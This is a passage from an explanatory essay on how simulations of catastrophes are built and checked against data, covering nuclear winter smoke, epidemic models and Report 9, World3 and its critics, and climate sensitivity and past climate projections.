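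Reisner's group conceded that more research was needed on the heat from condensing water. According to the National Academies, more recent simulations show that condensation can raise a plume by several kilometres. That is roughly the difference in height between soot that washes out in a week and soot that stays up for years. On the other hand, nobody has shown that concrete cities would burn as Hiroshima did. The Nagasaki fire covered only about a quarter of the area of the Hiroshima fire, and researchers suspect that hills, firebreaks and a shortage of fuel explain the difference.

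Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same hundred-weapon war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They joined a model of individual plumes to a global climate model. Fires weak enough to leave their smoke at 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on the climate, but the effect grew as the fires became more intense. This suggests that each side could be right about the fires it assumes.

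Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted them. Ross attributes the split to institutional interests and sides with the civilian scientists. The split is a reason to have outsiders check both groups' work, but it can't be used to determine how high smoke rises above a burning city.

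### Fires that have already burned

Large fires started without nuclear weapons offer a partial test of nuclear winter. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Sagan warned that the smoke might reach the stratosphere and harm harvests in South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf at noon and cooled the region by several degrees, but little of it rose high enough, and Asia was spared, as Sagan acknowledged in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). The oil fires were a poor model of a burning city, though, because they burned separately in dry desert air, without one large column of rising air above them.

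Wildfires have since given the opposite result. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres and climbed to 23 kilometres over the following weeks. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, reports that the plume lasted almost nine months and that soot was the key to its rapid rise. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–2020 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in about three months. Self-lofting therefore happens in the real atmosphere as well as in simulations. These observations provide much less evidence about whether a city fire can lift its smoke to 10 or 12 kilometres, which has to happen first.

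Wildfire smoke also differs from the smoke in the models. A simulation matched the rise of the Australian plume when soot made up about 2.5% of the smoke and other organic particles the rest. Coupe and colleagues, like several other teams, assumed pure soot, which absorbs more sunlight and rises faster. Nobody knows what mix of soot and other particles a burning city would produce.

The National Academies used the Australian fires to estimate h, the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. They estimated from satellite data that there were 7.5 ± 5 million tonnes of smoke at the surface and 1.1 ± 0.9 million tonnes in the stratosphere. They drew many random pairs from these two ranges and found an average share of 28 ± 27%. Dividing one central estimate by the other gives 15%. The average is higher, probably because a few draws with very little smoke at the surface give very large shares.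 Even for a fire that several satellites observed from start to finish, the share is uncertain by far more than a factor of two.

The 2025 review did no modelling of its own and did not connect its war scenarios to outcomes. It found the largest uncertainties in the first and last steps, which are the fires and their emissions, and how people and economies would respond. It mainly proposes that research groups run many models on the same inputs and compare the results. Ordinary work, such as mapping how much fuel modern cities contain or measuring the smoke from urban fires, could narrow some of the gaps. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

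These models only project what would happen if a given nuclear war occurred, and don't estimate the chance of one. To calculate a yearly risk, someone has to supply the probability of each war, which counting past wars barely constrains.

### How an epidemic multiplies

Epidemiologists have far more data than students of nuclear war, since measles and influenza return every few years. Their basic equations go back to William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, who published them in 1927. The equations divide a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease, S, those who are infectious, I, and those who have recovered or died. In daily steps they are:

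S(t+1) = S(t) − β × S(t) × I(t) / N

I(t+1) = I(t) + β × S(t) × I(t) / N − γ × I(t)

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if nobody else had had the disease, and γ is the share of infectious people who stop being infectious each day. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is β/γ, the number of people each case infects at the start of the epidemic. If β is 0.48 and people stay infectious for five days on average, so that γ is 0.2, then R₀ is 2.4 and the number of infectious people at first grows by 28% a day.

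Growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. It stops once fewer than 1/R₀ of the population remain susceptible, which for an R₀ of 2.4 happens after 58% have caught the disease. But many people are infectious at that moment, so the epidemic carries on past this point. If the time steps are very short, the share *z* who are eventually infected satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

which gives about 88%.

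These equations work because infection does pass from person to person. The difficulty is β, which depends on both the virus and how often people meet. If people in the example cut their contacts by half, the number of infectious people grows by 4% a day and is nine times as high after eight weeks. If they cut their contacts by 60%, the number falls slowly and is about a third lower after eight weeks. Few surveys could reliably measure the difference between a 50% and a 60% cut, but it changes the forecast by a factor of 14.

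Modellers can write an equation for fear too. Joshua Weitz and colleagues (2020) did this in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics*. In the simplest form of their idea, β becomes

β = β₀ / (1 + D/d)

where D is the number of deaths per day and d is the number at which people halve their contacts. With an R₀ of 2.4, and while most people are still susceptible, deaths level off at about 1.4 × d. If people halve their contacts at 100 deaths a day, the epidemic settles near 140 a day, and if they wait for 1,000, it settles near 1,400. The death toll then depends mostly on d, which describes public opinion. Biologists can't measure it in a laboratory, it differs between countries, and it changes as people grow tired of staying at home.

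### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They adapted a simulation they had built for influenza, in which individual people live in households, go to school or work, and infect one another. They used a central R₀ of 2.4 and assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die.

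In the simulation with no measures and no change in anyone's behaviour, 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States caught the virus. About 510,000 died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overcrowded hospitals. A rough hand calculation gives a similar British figure: if 81% of 66 million people are infected and 0.9% of those die, there are about 480,000 deaths. The simulation's detail made little difference to this total, but was more useful for estimating when the deaths would come and what different measures would do.

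Ferguson's team then compared two strategies. *Mitigation* meant slowing the epidemic by isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others. It roughly halved deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain, but peak demand for intensive care was still about eight times what hospitals could provide. *Suppression* meant cutting contacts across the whole population until each case infected fewer than one other person. British deaths over two years then ranged from several thousand to tens of thousands, depending on R₀, the measures and how quickly the government reimposed them. But the measures had to be in force most of the time until a vaccine arrived, because the epidemic returned whenever they ended. A week after the report, the British government ordered a lockdown.

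The 510,000 figure was an estimate of deaths in Britain if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own. Report 9 described that scenario as unlikely. Critics later treated the figure as a failed prediction, because Britain recorded fewer than 200,000 Covid deaths in the two years after the report. But Britain did go into lockdown, and many people had begun to stay at home before then.

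This defence also means that if the condition is never met, no death count can show whether the estimate of 510,000 deaths was right. Researchers can still test parts of the model. Imperial's Report 34, from October 2020, used antibody surveys to estimate that about 1.15% of infected people die in a typical high-income country, somewhat above the 0.9% in Report 9. Researchers can also run the model with the measures a government actually took and compare the result with what happened.

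*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues, 2021) thoroughly tests the parameters of CovidSim, the public version of Imperial's code, and compares its results with observed deaths. The results were most sensitive to 19 of the code's 940 parameters, including how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how quickly cases isolate and how well social distancing works. The code magnified uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300%. Even with this spread, the simulated deaths fitted the observed ones badly, so Edeling and colleagues concluded that the structure of the model and the choice of scenario mattered as well as the parameters.

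A single published curve of deaths therefore gave policymakers a false sense of precision. The finding is less damaging to the main advice in Report 9, because mitigation would have had to do eight times better than simulated to keep intensive care within capacity. Even if the simulated result was off by a factor of two or three, mitigation would not have been enough.

### Forecasts for the coming weeks

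Other teams published predictions for stated dates before anyone knew the outcome. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected these from more than 90 groups and combined them each week into an ensemble. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of 27 models with that of a naive baseline, which in effect assumed that next week would look like this week. A third of the models failed to beat it. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster from April 2020 to October 2021.

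Forecasts quickly became less accurate at longer range, with errors three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Deaths are easy to forecast two weeks ahead because most of the people who will die by then have already caught the virus, and many have tested positive. To forecast five months ahead, a forecaster has to guess how people and governments will react, when a new variant will appear and how many people will accept a vaccine. An ensemble can average out its members' separate mistakes, but not a mistake they all share, such as failing to account for a new variant.

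The forecasters had daily counts of the disease's cases and deaths from across the country, and they got new scores every week. Few people who simulate catastrophes will ever have a better chance to learn from their errors.

### The stocks and loops of World3

World3, a world model in the older sense of the term, covered far more than the spread of a virus. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which they wrote at MIT for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, scientists and officials. The engineer Jay Forrester had built its simpler predecessor for the book *World Dynamics* (1971).

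The model tracks a handful of *stocks*, amounts that rise and fall over time. The most important are population, industrial capital such as factories and machines, farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. *Flows* such as births, investment and mining change the stocks, and the stocks also change the flows, which creates feedback loops. Factories produce goods, and people can invest some of those goods in more factories, so capital grows exponentially. Other loops hold growth back. As miners use up the best ores, they need more capital to extract each tonne, which leaves less to invest elsewhere.

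In the *standard run*, the modellers assumed that the relationships of the past would continue. They gave the world enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at the rate of use at that time, which sounds like plenty. But if use grows by a share *r* each year, a supply that would last *s* years at today's rate will last only

T = ln(1 + r × s) / r

years. With growth of 4% a year, 250 years shrink to 60. In the standard run, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century, because more and more capital goes into extracting poorer and poorer resources. Farms depend on industry for fertilizer and machines, so food production falls too. Population goes on growing until about the middle of the century and then drops as death rates rise.

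Finding more resources does not help much. Doubling the supply in the formula makes it last 76 years instead of 60. When the modellers doubled the resources in World3, industry grew for longer and then pollution caused the collapse. They warned readers not to take the dates as exact predictions and meant the runs to show only the general pattern, in which growth overshoots a limit and collapses.

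### What technology does to the result

The formula also shows how much depends on technology. Suppose the demand for goods grows by 4% a year, but engineers steadily reduce the amount of resources that each product needs:

| Yearly fall in resources per product | How long the supply lasts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 years |
| 2% | 90 years |
| 4% | 250 years |
| 5% | forever |

In the last row, total use shrinks by about 1% a year, so all future use adds up to about 100 years' worth at today's rate. Changing one parameter by a few percentage points moves the result from collapse in two generations to no collapse.

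Robert Boyd demonstrated this on Forrester's model in *World Dynamics: A Note* (1972), published in *Science*. Boyd added technology as another stock and let its growth raise food production and reduce both pollution and the use of resources, as a technological optimist would expect. The collapse disappeared, and growth led to a high standard of living instead. This showed that the model could not be used to settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists, since each side could get its own conclusion by putting in its own assumption.

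A group at the University of Sussex reached a similar verdict on World3 itself. Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt edited the group's critique, *Thinking about the Future* (1973), which includes Freeman's chapter "Malthus with a Computer". The group found that adding steady technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it could postpone the collapse indefinitely. William Nordhaus complained in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973) that Forrester had not based any relationship in the earlier model on actual data.

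The MIT team had simulated better technology. In one run they gave the world almost unlimited resources, cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, doubled farm yields and made birth control perfect, and growth still ended before 2100. But most of these were one-time improvements, which exponential growth soon overtakes. The Sussex group instead let technology keep improving every year. The MIT team replied that technology costs money, arrives late and causes problems of its own, and that nobody can assume it will improve exponentially forever.

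Both sides had a point, and more computing could not have settled the dispute. To settle it, they needed a measured law linking research spending to the rate of improvement, for the whole world and for a century ahead. Economists had some data on past productivity but no such law. The MIT team's assumption of one-off improvements was therefore as much a guess as Boyd's optimism, and it determined the result.

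### Fifty years of data

Enough time has passed to compare World3 with history. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared data on population, food, industrial output, resources, pollution and human welfare with four scenarios: the standard run, a run with twice the resources, a run with very rapid technical progress and a run in which society chooses to stop growing. The data fitted the doubled-resources and technology runs best. Output stops growing in both within a decade or two, but only the doubled-resources run ends in collapse. The standard run, which had fitted best in Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, was no longer one of the two closest, and the run in which society chooses to stop growing fitted worst.

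The differences between the scenarios were often small, as Herrington acknowledged, because the four runs hardly separate before about 2020. A match with fifty years of growth is some evidence that the modellers got the growth loops roughly right. The comparison was worth making, since a mismatch would have discredited the model, but simply extending the trends of 1970 would also have predicted growth. The loops that produce the collapse, through costly resources or accumulated pollution, have had little effect on the world's totals so far, so the data provide almost no evidence of their strength.

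In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the parameters of a later version of World3 to fit data on the world's development better. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before. This is calibration, not a hindcast. It shows that the model can fit the past without large changes to its parameters, and that the better fit doesn't remove the collapse. But Nebel and colleagues kept the equations, so their result can't answer Boyd's objection to them. The recalibrated model's industrial output peaks in about the mid-2020s, so several more years of growth in actual industrial output would count against it.

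## How climate models are built and tested

Climate models, like World3, simulate the whole planet a century ahead. But modellers take most of the equations from physics that other scientists had tested long before anyone worried about global warming. Modellers have published projections since 1970, so researchers can now compare the early ones with what happened. Few other simulations of the distant future have either advantage, which makes climate models a useful standard for judging the rest. Their main weakness is clouds, which are too small to simulate directly but have a large effect on the result.

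### From physical laws to a grid

To build a climate model, researchers divide the atmosphere and the ocean into a three-dimensional grid of cells. For each cell, the computer stores quantities such as temperature, pressure, wind and moisture. It then applies conservation laws. Mass, energy and momentum do not appear from nowhere or vanish, so whatever leaves one cell has to enter another or escape to space. The equation for the heat H in a cell looks much like the one for the dam:

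H(t+1) = H(t) + heat in − heat out

Sunlight, infrared radiation and moving air all carry heat in and out. Climate models calculate winds and currents using the Navier–Stokes equations, which are Newton's laws of motion written for fluids.

The time steps have to be short. A jet-stream wind of 100 metres per second crosses a cell 100 kilometres wide in about 17 minutes. In the simplest schemes, a longer step would make air skip over whole cells, and the errors would grow until the run failed. With a step every 15 minutes, a simulated century takes about 3.5 million steps.

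Smaller cells give more detail but take much more computation. Halving their width requires four times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so eight times as much computation. Going from 100 kilometres to 3 takes about 37,000 times as much. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) describes a model with 3-kilometre cells that the US Department of Energy ran in 2022 on what was then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Even these cells are too big to simulate low clouds, which can be only metres across. Tapio Schneider, a climate physicist at the California Institute of Technology, estimates that simulating them would take about 100 billion times today's computing power.

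Modellers therefore parametrize clouds, as the dam's engineers did with soil and roots. A cell with an average relative humidity of 80% has no cloud if the moisture is perfectly even, but real air has damper and drier patches. One simple rule estimates the share C of the cell that clouds cover from its average humidity h and a threshold h₀ at which the first clouds form:

C = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))

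If h is 0.8, clouds cover 18% of the cell when h₀ is 0.7 and 11% when h₀ is 0.75. No law of physics determines h₀. George Matheou, who studies clouds at the University of Connecticut, told Quanta Magazine that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover can change the projected warming by several degrees.

Modellers adjust such numbers until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. This form of calibration, called tuning, involves judgement because several combinations of parameters may fit the data about equally well. Schneider's group is trying to make tuning less subjective. With colleagues at Google, they simulated more than 8,000 small patches of cloud in great detail, at 500 places over the Pacific, and used the results to set the parameters of a global model. Other groups are replacing the cloud rules, or nearly the whole model, with programs that learn from weather data.

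### The energy balance in one line

A much simpler model is enough to estimate how far the planet will warm. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the infrared heat on its way out, so adding more of it makes Earth gain energy. Researchers call the extra heating the *forcing*, F, and measure it in watts per square metre. As the surface warms by ΔT degrees, it sends more heat to space, and the remaining imbalance N is

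N = F − λ × ΔT

Here λ is the feedback strength, the extra heat that Earth loses for each degree of warming. Warming stops when N reaches zero, so the final warming is F/λ. For a doubling of CO₂, the result is the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, put the forcing from doubled CO₂ at 3.93 watts per square metre. With a λ of 1.3, the sensitivity is

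3.93 / 1.3 ≈ 3.0°C

Laboratory measurements of how CO₂ absorbs infrared help to determine the top number to within about 12%. The bottom number is harder to estimate. If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 3.2 and the planet would warm by only 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. These feedbacks make λ smaller and so increase the warming.

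Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, and either effect can change as temperatures rise. Forster and colleagues estimate that changes in clouds reduce λ by 0.42, with a very likely range from −0.10 to 0.94. Varying this one number while keeping everything else fixed gives:

| Reduction in λ from clouds | λ | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.82 | 2.2°C |
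| 0.42 | 1.30 | 3.0°C |
| 0.94 | 0.78 | 5.0°C |

The steps in the first column are equal, but the warming falls by 0.8°C in one direction and rises by 2°C in the other because λ is in the denominator. Symmetrical uncertainty about clouds therefore produces a long tail of very high warming.

The equation can also be stepped through time. Suppose CO₂ doubles overnight and all the extra heat goes into the top 100 metres or so of the ocean, which need about 10 watts per square metre for a year to warm by one degree:

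ΔT(t+1) = ΔT(t) + (3.9 − 1.3 × ΔT(t)) / 10

The surface warms by 0.39°C in the first year, by 1.5°C after five years and by 2.25°C after ten. The real ocean also mixes heat into its depths, which slows the warming further. Modellers therefore use a second measure, the *transient climate response*, which is the warming reached when CO₂ has doubled after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. The best estimate in the IPCC chapter is 1.8°C, well below the eventual 3°C.

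### The data behind the numbers

Climate modellers have several independent sets of observations, and each limits a different part of the model.

| Data | Period covered | What they help to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometers on land, ships and buoys | From about 1850 | How much the surface has warmed |
| Satellites | From the 1970s, with continuous measurements of Earth's energy budget from 2000 | Cloud cover, reflected sunlight, heat lost to space, temperature high in the atmosphere |
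| Ocean floats that dive to 2,000 metres | From about 2000 | How much heat the sea is storing |
| Ice cores | Up to 800,000 years | Past greenhouse gases and polar temperatures |
| Reanalysis | Several decades | Past winds, humidity and pressure across the whole globe |

The floats matter so much because the ocean absorbs about 91% of the extra heat and the air only about 1%. Forster and colleagues used these records to check the energy balance. They calculated from the forcing and feedbacks that Earth should have gained about 340 zettajoules of heat between 1971 and 2018 (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules). Measurements, mostly from the ocean, gave 284, with a range from 96 to 471. The two figures agree within their wide margins of error.

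Climate modellers compare their results with reanalysis, a complete record of past weather that is partly simulated. To produce it, meteorologists run a weather model forward for a few hours, correct it with the observations from that time, and repeat this through decades of records. The model fills in the places where nobody took a reading. Where there were few readings, as over a remote ocean in 1950, a match between a climate model and the reanalysis may mainly show that the two models contain similar equations.

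### A prediction from 1967

Before the late 1960s, estimates of the warming from CO₂ varied widely. In 1963 the physicist Fritz Möller calculated the heat budget at the ground, neglecting convection, the rising of warm air. He found that his result depended so heavily on his assumptions that he called the whole theory "very questionable", according to *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* by the climate scientist John Mitchell.

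Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald solved this problem in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967). Their model was a single column of air representing the global average. When the temperature fell too steeply with height, the program mixed heat upwards to imitate convection. They also held relative humidity fixed, so warmer air contained more water vapour. This made the surface temperature almost twice as sensitive to CO₂ as it was with a fixed amount of vapour. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) shows that earlier researchers had used each of these ideas, but none had combined them with realistic calculations of radiation.

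In the model, with average cloud cover, doubling CO₂ from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.36°C, and halving it cooled the surface by 2.28°C. Doubling CO₂ also warmed the lower atmosphere but cooled the stratosphere, because extra CO₂ in that thin air sends more heat to space. A stronger Sun should have warmed the entire atmosphere (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere*, 2021). Satellites and other instruments later recorded the stratospheric cooling. Some of it came from the loss of ozone, especially in the lower stratosphere, but it is still strong evidence for the model, because Manabe and Wetherald could not have tuned it to measurements that did not yet exist.

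The surface result is weaker evidence. With clear skies, the column warmed by almost exactly today's best estimate of 3°C, but Jeevanjee and colleagues attribute some of this agreement to luck. Manabe and Wetherald left out the feedbacks from clouds and melting ice, which would have added warming, and errors in their radiation figures made up for the missing warming.

### Seventeen old projections

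*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough check on old climate models. It compares 17 projections of global temperature, published from 1970 to 2001, with the warming observed after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. It counts a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming includes zero.

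Their first test compared the warming over time, and 10 of the 17 passed. But a projection can fail this test because the modellers guessed wrongly about emissions. Some early modellers expected 450 parts per million of CO₂ by 2020, as the climate scientists who run the website RealClimate (2019) point out, and the actual figure was about 414. The second test therefore compared the warming per unit of forcing:

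implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where 3.7 is the forcing that they used for doubled CO₂. Suppose a model projects 1°C of warming from 2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, but countries cut their emissions, the forcing rises by only 1 watt and the world warms by 0.5°C. The projection is twice too high on the first test. On the second, the model and the world both warmed by half a degree per watt, and the implied response is 1.85°C in each case. This shows that the modellers were right about how the climate responds to heating, even though they were wrong about how much heating there would be. On this test, 14 of the 17 passed.

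The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. His middle path, Scenario B, overestimated the later warming by about 54%. But its forcing rose 27% too fast, mostly because Hansen's team expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Correcting for this, by dividing 1.54 by 1.27, leaves an excess of about 21%. Some of that excess arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which makes the modelled trends about 7% higher. The rest is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

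Correcting for the forcing can also reveal faults. Hausfather's team gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature never changes. Here are the scores for Hansen's Scenario B, the IPCC's first report, and projections from the early 1970s by J. Murray Mitchell and by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider:

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
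|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, Scenario B, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's projection was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled out. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out the way the ocean delays warming, which made the warming too strong, and every greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made the forcing too weak. Because of cases like this, the average skill across all 17 projections was 0.69 on both tests.

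Climate modellers cannot easily abuse the second test by blaming every failure on the inputs, because other scientists estimate the forcing separately, largely from measured gas concentrations. Defenders of Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths had no comparable measure of how much people would have changed their behaviour without a lockdown.

The 17 projections are not independent trials, because three came from Hansen's 1988 model and two from an earlier one. The test also covers only the global average temperature, which is much easier to project than rainfall in a particular country. Even so, the early results are impressive, because scientists in 1970 thought the world had been cooling for decades, and extending that trend would have projected more cooling instead of the warming that occurred.

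### Scenarios and shared experiments

Climate models take future human activity, such as how much coal people burn, as given. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) set aside the question of future emissions and assessed how well scientists could project the climate if they knew the future path of CO₂. Modellers still divide the work this way. Other researchers write *emissions scenarios*, which are internally consistent stories about population, energy and policy, and convert them into emissions and then into gas concentrations. The climate model then produces a conditional projection for each path.

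One widely used set takes its labels from the forcing in 2100, from 2.6 watts per square metre on the lowest path to 8.5 on the highest. The transient climate response gives a rough idea of the warming on each:

1.8 × 2.6 / 3.93 ≈ 1.2°C

1.8 × 8.5 / 3.93 ≈ 3.9°C

If the response is at the low or high end of its likely range (1.4 or 2.2 instead of 1.8), the second figure becomes 3.0 or 4.8°C. Even 3.0°C is far above the warming on the low path, so emissions matter more here than the remaining uncertainty about the physics. But the scenarios have no probabilities. Many energy researchers now think the highest path is improbable because it assumes a huge expansion of coal, and a climate model can't test whether that expansion will happen. Anyone who wants to know the chance of 4°C of warming has to estimate the chance of the emissions separately, just as someone studying nuclear winter has to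 estimate the chance of the war.

Since the 1990s, modelling groups around the world have run the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In one, each group raises CO₂ by 1% a year. In another, it quadruples CO₂ at once and simulates at least the next 150 years. The groups also simulate the past century and a half, and the future under shared scenarios. Because the inputs are the same, any large difference between the results must come from the models. More than half of the spread comes from how the models treat clouds, according to Quanta Magazine, so researchers know which part of the models to examine. The National Academies want nuclear winter groups to run shared experiments for the same reason.

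As with the Covid forecasts, the average of many climate models is usually closer to the observations than most individual models are. But modeling groups share code and ideas and tune their models to the same records, so agreement among twenty models is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent measurements.

### Forty years of the same range

In a 1979 report, nine scientists, led by Jule Charney of MIT, estimated the warming from doubled CO₂ as "near 3℃ with a probable error of 1.5℃" (quoted in Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*). In 2013, the IPCC gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, although computers had become millions of times faster. The IPCC's range did have a clearer meaning, because it came with a probability of at least 66%, while Charney's group had given no probability.

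One reason is that there is only one climate history to learn from, and people changed several things in it at once. They added greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and *aerosols*, tiny particles from burning coal and oil, which cool it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity had warmed the surface by 1.29°C by 2019, with a total forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre, and that Earth was still gaining about 0.79 watts. Rearranging the energy balance gives

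λ = (F − N) / ΔT = (2.72 − 0.79) / 1.29 ≈ 1.5

and a sensitivity of about 2.6°C. But the forcing could be anywhere from 1.96 to 3.48, chiefly because nobody knows how much the aerosols cool. The first value gives a sensitivity of 4.3°C and the second gives 1.9°C, so this simple calculation from the historical record brings back most of Charney's range. Feedbacks may also change as the pattern of warming across the oceans shifts, so the true upper end could be higher still.

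Researchers eventually narrowed the range by combining kinds of evidence with different sources of error. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) used studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. All three are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C. The last ice age is the best evidence against values above 4.5°C, because its low CO₂ and huge ice sheets would probably have cooled a climate that sensitive more than they did. Together, the three kinds of evidence give a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. This range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when the team changed its assumptions.

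The narrower range depends on the three kinds of evidence being largely independent. Sherwood's team used climate models to help interpret all three, so an error common to those models could distort every estimate in the same direction. In 2021 the IPCC gave a similar but slightly wider likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and it could not rule out values above 5°C.

### Models that ran too hot

While this range was narrowing, the models' results were diverging. In the latest completed round of the comparison project, published from about 2019, sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C, with a higher average and a wider spread than in the round before. Forster and colleagues trace the higher sensitivity of some models to simulated clouds outside the tropics, which modellers had changed to match satellite images better.

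Improving one part of a model can therefore make its overall result worse. The old error in the clouds had probably been hiding another error, as in Mitchell's projection. The modellers had no single number to check this against, but when researchers compared the hottest models with the warming of recent decades and with ancient climates, several fitted poorly. The IPCC therefore used several kinds of evidence to narrow its range of projected temperatures, rather than simply averaging the models. It kept the hottest models as a guide to unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

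Climate scientists could reject their colleagues' newest models within a few years because they could check them against evidence from an ice age. World3's critics could show that its result depended on an assumption about technology, but they had no comparable evidence with which to check that assumption.

### Clouds and the recent heat

Global temperatures jumped in 2023 and rose again in 2024, which by most records was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Greenhouse gases and El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, explained much of the jump but apparently not all of it. Helge Goessling, Thomas Rackow and Thomas Jung estimated in *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo* (2025) that known causes left about 0.2°C of the warming in 2023 unexplained. They found that Earth had reflected unusually little sunlight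 that year, largely because there were fewer low clouds over the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes.

Researchers disagree about why the clouds thinned. Natural variation may explain some of the thinning, in which case the clouds should partly recover. Cleaner air may also have contributed. Since 2020, international rules have cut the sulphur permitted in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and China had already greatly reduced its sulphur pollution, so there are fewer particles for cloud droplets to form on. Finally, warming itself may be removing the clouds, a feedback that would mean λ is smaller than most researchers think.

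Hansen and colleagues argued in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025) that aerosols had been hiding more warming than the IPCC assumed and that climate sensitivity is about 4.5°C. If aerosols cancelled more of the greenhouse forcing, the total forcing was smaller, so the climate must be more sensitive to explain the warming that occurred. But most other estimates of the effect of the shipping rules are considerably smaller, and a sensitivity of 4.5°C is hard to reconcile with the ice-age evidence. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Gunnar Myhre and colleagues, 2025) found that models with sensitivities below about 2.5°C failed to reproduce the satellite measurements since 2001. This is evidence against the lowest values, but it doesn't support one as high as Hansen's.

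Clouds were still the largest source of uncertainty in climate projections in early 2026, when Quanta Magazine surveyed the field. More measurements should help show whether cleaner air or a climate feedback caused most of the change in Earth's energy budget. The effect of cleaner air should level off once the pollution has gone, whereas a feedback would continue as the planet warmed. But the satellite record of the energy budget is only about 25 years long, which is short for separating a trend from natural swings.

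### Conditions that nobody has observed

Data are scarcest for the most dangerous outcomes. A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. For example, the Greenland ice sheet might melt past the point of recovery, or the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards might collapse. Ice cores show that Greenland warmed abruptly several times during the last ice age, so the climate can change suddenly. But those changes began in a much colder world, and scientists have measured the Atlantic circulation continuously only since 2004. Different models put the thresholds at different levels, and modellers who tune their models to match a stable century may make the simulated climate too stable.

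Climate modellers are in a better position to simulate the gradual response to CO₂, even though no human has lived with 600 parts per million. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) calls it infeasible to learn this response from observations alone, because data for many of the relevant conditions do not exist. But physicists can fill a tube with as much CO₂ as they like and measure the infrared it absorbs, and energy is conserved in any climate. Modellers can therefore use the tested parts of the model under new conditions, and roughly check the whole model against ancient climates.

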